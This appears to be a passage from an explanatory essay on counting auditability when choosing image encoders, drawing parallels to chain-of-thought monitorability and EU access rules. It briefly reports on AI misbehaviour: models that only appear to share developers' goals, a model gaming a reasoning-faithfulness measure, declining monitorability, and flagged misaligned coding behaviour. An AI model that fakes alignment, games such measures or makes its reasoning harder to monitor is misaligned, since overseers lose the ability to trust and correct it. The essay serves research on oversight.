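To find the cause, they trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The noise did more damage to models that were pretrained longer. A simple linear network shows why this can happen. As training continues, the network learns weaker and weaker features. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise in the weights adds about 2dγ²σ to it, where d is the network's width and γ is the size of the noise.

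Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4, and the noise adds back 1, so the network is still better off. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04, and the noise adds 0.1. The weaker feature therefore improves the original network but makes it worse once its weights change. A linear probe keeps the encoder's weights frozen, so it cannot detect this fragility.

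Developers may be able to reduce the problem without stopping pretraining early. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace part of the problem to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which makes the loss more sensitive to changes in the weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a pretraining method designed to reduce this sensitivity also reduces the damage from fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models pretrained with a stronger penalty on large weights performed better after fine-tuning. Two models pretrained differently could therefore score similarly before fine-tuning but differ in how safely developers can adjust them.

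## Whether auditability should count in choosing a model

Higher interpretability scores have not yet led to clearly better audits, so a developer has little reason to reject a much stronger encoder because of a low score. Using the score to choose between encoders that transfer about equally well is easier to defend, because a wrong choice would do little harm. AI companies already report how well monitors can follow their language models' written reasoning. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should give evaluators access to models' internals, but they don't have to make those internals readable.

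### How developers choose now

According to Balestriero and LeCun, developers commonly compare versions of an encoder during training by tracking accuracy on a labelled task, sometimes along with label-free statistics of the embeddings. Users often compare finished encoders by their average accuracy over several datasets.

An average can hide large differences even in transfer. In Balestriero and LeCun's tests on eight datasets, an I-JEPA encoder trained on the large ImageNet-22K collection averaged 80.8%, and a modified version trained on the standard ImageNet averaged 80.7%. But the ImageNet-22K encoder scored much higher on flowers (98.5% compared with 88.1%) and much lower on cars (49.8% compared with 61.3%). The number of labels can also change a ranking. A convolutional LeJEPA encoder beat a LeJEPA transformer by 2.0 points with one labelled example per class, but lost by 1.9 points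 with all the labels.

LeJEPA's training loss can be used to choose a model without labels. Across many training runs, Balestriero and LeCun found a rank correlation of about 0.85 between low loss and high linear-probe accuracy. They raised it to nearly 0.99 by dividing the loss by λ^0.4, where λ is the weight of SIGReg in the loss. If one run has a loss of 0.30 with λ = 0.05 and another has a loss of 0.36 with λ = 0.1, the rescaled losses are 0.99 and 0.90, so the second run is probably better despite its higher original loss.

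This method saves labels but ignores readability. Like linear-probe accuracy, LeJEPA's loss stays the same when a rotation mixes properties across coordinates.

### Three ways to add auditability

A developer could use an auditability score as a tie-breaker. They would decide in advance how much transfer they are willing to give up at most, keep every encoder within that margin of the one that transfers best, and choose the most auditable of those.

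A developer can instead set a minimum auditability score, reject every encoder below it, and choose the one with the best transfer from the rest. This guarantees the minimum score but does not limit how much transfer is lost.

Auditability could also become part of the training objective:

L = L(pretraining) + μ · L(unreadability)

Here μ sets how much pretraining loss the developer will accept for a given gain in readability. Only this option can produce an encoder more readable than existing ones. The penalty ranges from about a point of accuracy for some sparse image embeddings to at least 100 times the computation for weight-sparse language models.

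### Choosing between CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP

The clicking experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* provides a real case for the tie-breaker. CLIP scored 79.7 on localizability, about eight points more than SigLIP (71.4) and DINOv2 (71.0). The paper describes the three as matching in ImageNet accuracy, but this is only roughly true. DINOv2 has an accuracy of 84.0%, SigLIP 80.0% and CLIP 78.2%, so the choice depends on the margin:

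| Accuracy the developer will give up | Encoders within the margin | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 points | DINOv2 | DINOv2 |
| 4 to 5.7 points | DINOv2, SigLIP | SigLIP |
| 5.8 points or more | DINOv2, SigLIP, CLIP | CLIP |

In the middle row, the developer loses four points of accuracy to gain 0.4 points of localizability, which is a bad trade. A sensible rule would set a small margin for lost accuracy and ignore small differences in auditability.

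Adding DINOv3 to the list makes the choice much easier, because it is only 0.1 points less accurate than DINOv2 and scores 79.6 on localizability, almost the same as CLIP. A developer who needs an encoder that can match photographs with captions might still have to choose between CLIP and SigLIP. CLIP is 1.8 points less accurate than SigLIP but scores 8.3 points higher on localizability. People's descriptions of CLIP's features were also more plausible, although they agreed with one another very slightly less.

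The eight-point gap between CLIP's and SigLIP's scores is smaller than it may sound. If 80% of the pixels in a heatmap are below average, CLIP's score corresponds to a click on a pixel hotter than 92% of the image, and SigLIP's to one hotter than 89%. The experiment did not test whether a difference of this size helps an examiner find a flaw.

A minimum score would make the choice more sensitive to small differences. With a minimum of 75, the developer could choose DINOv3, which has an accuracy of 83.9%. With a minimum of 80, only the two supervised encoders would pass, and the more accurate one has an accuracy of 78.9%. Raising the minimum by five points would therefore lower accuracy by five points, although DINOv3 misses the higher minimum by only 0.4 points. The smaller supervised encoder passes it by 0.3 points, and scored below DINOv3 with a different heatmap method. Nobody knows which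 score, if any, is high enough for a reliable audit.

### The case for counting auditability

DINOv2 and DINOv3 show that a developer can sometimes get more readable features with almost no loss of accuracy. A developer who looks only at transfer would pick between such encoders almost at random. Testing readability does not have to be expensive. The study recruited about 440 people and paid each $2.95, about $1,300 in total for six encoders, excluding platform fees, computing and the researchers' time.

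Even a poor measure of auditability can help break a tie between encoders. Suppose the measured score and true auditability both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. Choosing the highest-scoring of three encoders then raises true auditability by an average of 0.85r standard deviations compared with choosing at random. If r is 0.3, which is about the correlation that Wang, Hu and colleagues found between the interpretability of SAEs and their usefulness for steering, the gain is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If r is zero, the developer loses only the effort of testing and a little transfer. Choosing by score lowers auditability on average only if r is negative.

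High-stakes users have the most to gain from counting auditability when they choose a model. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* points out that people are considering these encoders for clinical decision support and autonomous driving. A hospital that builds a classifier on a frozen encoder cannot change how the encoder arranges its features, so choosing the encoder may be its only chance to influence that arrangement.

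An opponent could object that encoders tied on one benchmark may not be tied on others. DINOv3 and PEcore have the same accuracy on a version of ImageNet but differ by 17 points in segmentation. A developer who picked the more readable of two encoders with equal ImageNet accuracy might get much worse results on the task that matters. Comparing encoders on the tasks they are meant for avoids this problem, but it will leave fewer ties for auditability to break.

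### Objections and replies

Interpretability measures often disagree, as they did about GoogLeNet. A company could advertise whichever measure favored its own model.

Supporters can answer that transfer tests also give conflicting results, as those for flowers and cars show, and that users deal with this by choosing the test closest to their needs. An examiner who plans to rely on heatmaps could use localizability, for example. But localizability is a stand-in for what an auditor wants, which is to find flaws, whereas accuracy on flowers is exactly what someone building a flower classifier wants. Researchers could test flaw-finding directly by planting the same flaw in classifiers built on different encoders and comparing how often examiners find it.

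Another objection is that a developer could spend the money on testing behavior instead. In AuditBench, the most successful tool did not use the audited model's internals. However, behavioral tests cover only the situations that someone thought to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the language model's safety tests, acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

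Barez and colleagues also argue that safety measures based on behavior are not robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. But they are unsure whether current methods for studying internals can deal with these failures. Their argument is therefore a better reason to want auditable models than to trust any existing auditability score.

Better tools might also make the original arrangement of the features irrelevant. SAEs have not done this for CLIP and SigLIP, since the clicking experiment found a gap between them even though people were looking at SAE features. A better SAE could still close or reverse that gap, so a ranking made with today's tools may not last. DSReg can undo a rotation in simulated worlds, but may not work on photographs.

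No tool can recover information the encoder has thrown away. Lost information, such as where things are in an image, should therefore probably count more against a model's auditability than an awkward arrangement of features, which a later tool might fix.

The most serious objection is that a measure may stop working once people use it to choose models. If customers prefer encoders with high scores, developers have a reason to train for the score. Training a model on an interpretability signal could improve the signal without making the model easier to understand. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives an example from its own measure, which checks whether a language model's written reasoning names the factors that influenced its answer. A model could get a perfect score by naming every factor as influential, but a reader would learn nothing from that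 list.

Encoder scores have similar weaknesses. The clicking experiment tests only features that an SAE has found, so an SAE that left out the most confusing part of a representation could raise the score. This is a much bigger problem if the score is part of the training objective, where every step optimizes for it, than if it only breaks ties between encoders whose developers never tried to do well on it. Keeping some of the test images and methods private would also help.

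### The precedent of written reasoning

Developers of language models already face a similar choice. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and people or other models can monitor this text for misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposed that developers measure how well such monitoring works, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

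They gave three examples of such decisions:

- A developer might decide against a new architecture whose reasoning monitors cannot read, or release it and document the decision.
- If monitorability falls during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.
- If a training method greatly improves a model's alignment and makes its reasoning slightly harder to monitor, the developer might accept the loss.

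Korbak and colleagues treat monitorability as one consideration among several. They say it is unclear how much monitorability is enough, and they do not propose a minimum. They also warn that a firm commitment to preserve monitorability could rule out training methods that would make models safer.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, connect this problem to transfer. Training shapes a chain of thought to help the model produce a good answer, but a monitor uses the same text for a different task, predicting what the model will do. Ordinary training does not reward the model for keeping information that only the monitor needs, so the model may drop it, just as an encoder may drop details that do not help lower its loss.

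Anwar and colleagues demonstrated this by training a language model to reason more briefly. On a set of hard science questions, another model's rating of the reasoning's completeness and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then trained the model to write reasoning that was more informative about its own answers, without using feedback from a monitor. This recovered 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of the reduction in length. A term in the training objective can therefore improve auditability, at least for written reasoning, with a moderate loss of brevity.

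More capable models do not reliably have more monitorable reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that the relationship varied with the model and the subject. In one small model, mathematical ability and monitorability in mathematics rose together, but in other subjects ability and monitorability often moved in opposite directions. In another model, the correlation was negative for mathematics and positive for programming. A developer would have to measure monitorability separately from capability, as with image encoders.

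### What developers have done since

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture;
- how easily a person can read the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4;
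- how well the reasoning matches what the model actually computes;
- how often harmful behavior escapes the monitor;
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

No company reported all five, though each was reported by at least one company. The companies' results are hard to compare because their methods differ. Davies and Bearman still chose not to prescribe particular tests, partly because developers could then learn to do well on those tests alone.

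Davies and Bearman's comparison of monitors with and without access to the reasoning would be a useful template for studying image encoders. Researchers could have auditors examine a classifier with and without access to its encoder's internals, then compare how many flaws they find. This would measure the benefit to auditors directly and avoid much of the dispute over interpretability scores. Davies and Bearman add that if access to the reasoning stops helping, developers should reconsider how much effort to spend on preserving it. The same could apply to the effort spent on keeping features readable.

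OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 despite reporting that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). But OpenAI also judged Astra to be better aligned. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol. OpenAI called preserving monitorability a core goal of its research and said the results showed the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

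This resembles the third kind of decision that Korbak and colleagues described, although Davies and Bearman report a substantial decrease in monitorability rather than a slight one. They conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI does set a threshold for alignment, since models like Astra have to pass an alignment evaluation before the company uses them internally.

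Researchers have also tested a new architecture in the way Korbak and colleagues suggested. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared DiffusionGemma, which writes text in blocks, with Gemma, a more conventional language model. Monitors did about equally well with both. According to the paper, though, DiffusionGemma still produced its blocks one after another in these tests and probably does some reasoning that its text does not show.

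### Access to internals is not the same as readable internals

The most detailed official rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). Companies that sign it agree to give their evaluation teams adequate access to a model, including its activations and gradients "as appropriate". According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), independent outside evaluators should get similar access, which can include chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safety measures. Companies do not need outside evaluators if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find any after reasonable efforts.

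The code mentions readability in three places. It lists a lack of explainability or transparency as a possible source of risk, and gives transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of a safety measure. Companies must also report changes that affect how well their safety measures work, for example if a model's chain of thought becomes less legible. None of these provisions sets a minimum for how readable a model's activations must be. Companies must set limits on risk, with a safety margin, and may not release a model that exceeds them, but they define these limits mainly by what a model can do.

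Another provision requires a company to have "sufficient visibility" into an existing model's architecture, abilities and tendencies before treating it as a safe point of comparison. The code assumes that a company has this visibility into every model it developed itself, although a developer can have every weight and activation of a model and still not know what most of its features mean.

The code is also voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and the Commission can enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, including by requesting access to the models. Elsewhere, outside evaluators have largely depended on companies for access. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organization, notes that several have provided it voluntarily before releasing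 a model.

Companies' policies on access leave them considerable discretion. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind may share raw reasoning when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic says it would generally try to share details of a model's architecture if they are highly relevant to assessing risk, but warns that they could leak. Several developers have also shared raw reasoning with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, under agreed terms. These arrangements let outsiders see more, but they do not commit a company to building models that are easier to understand.

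Most image encoders are probably outside these rules. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices align with the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also uses legal thresholds for training computation. A hospital's image encoder could fall well below such a threshold even if doctors rely on it for important decisions. For now, the hospital itself would have to ask for evidence that the model can be audited.
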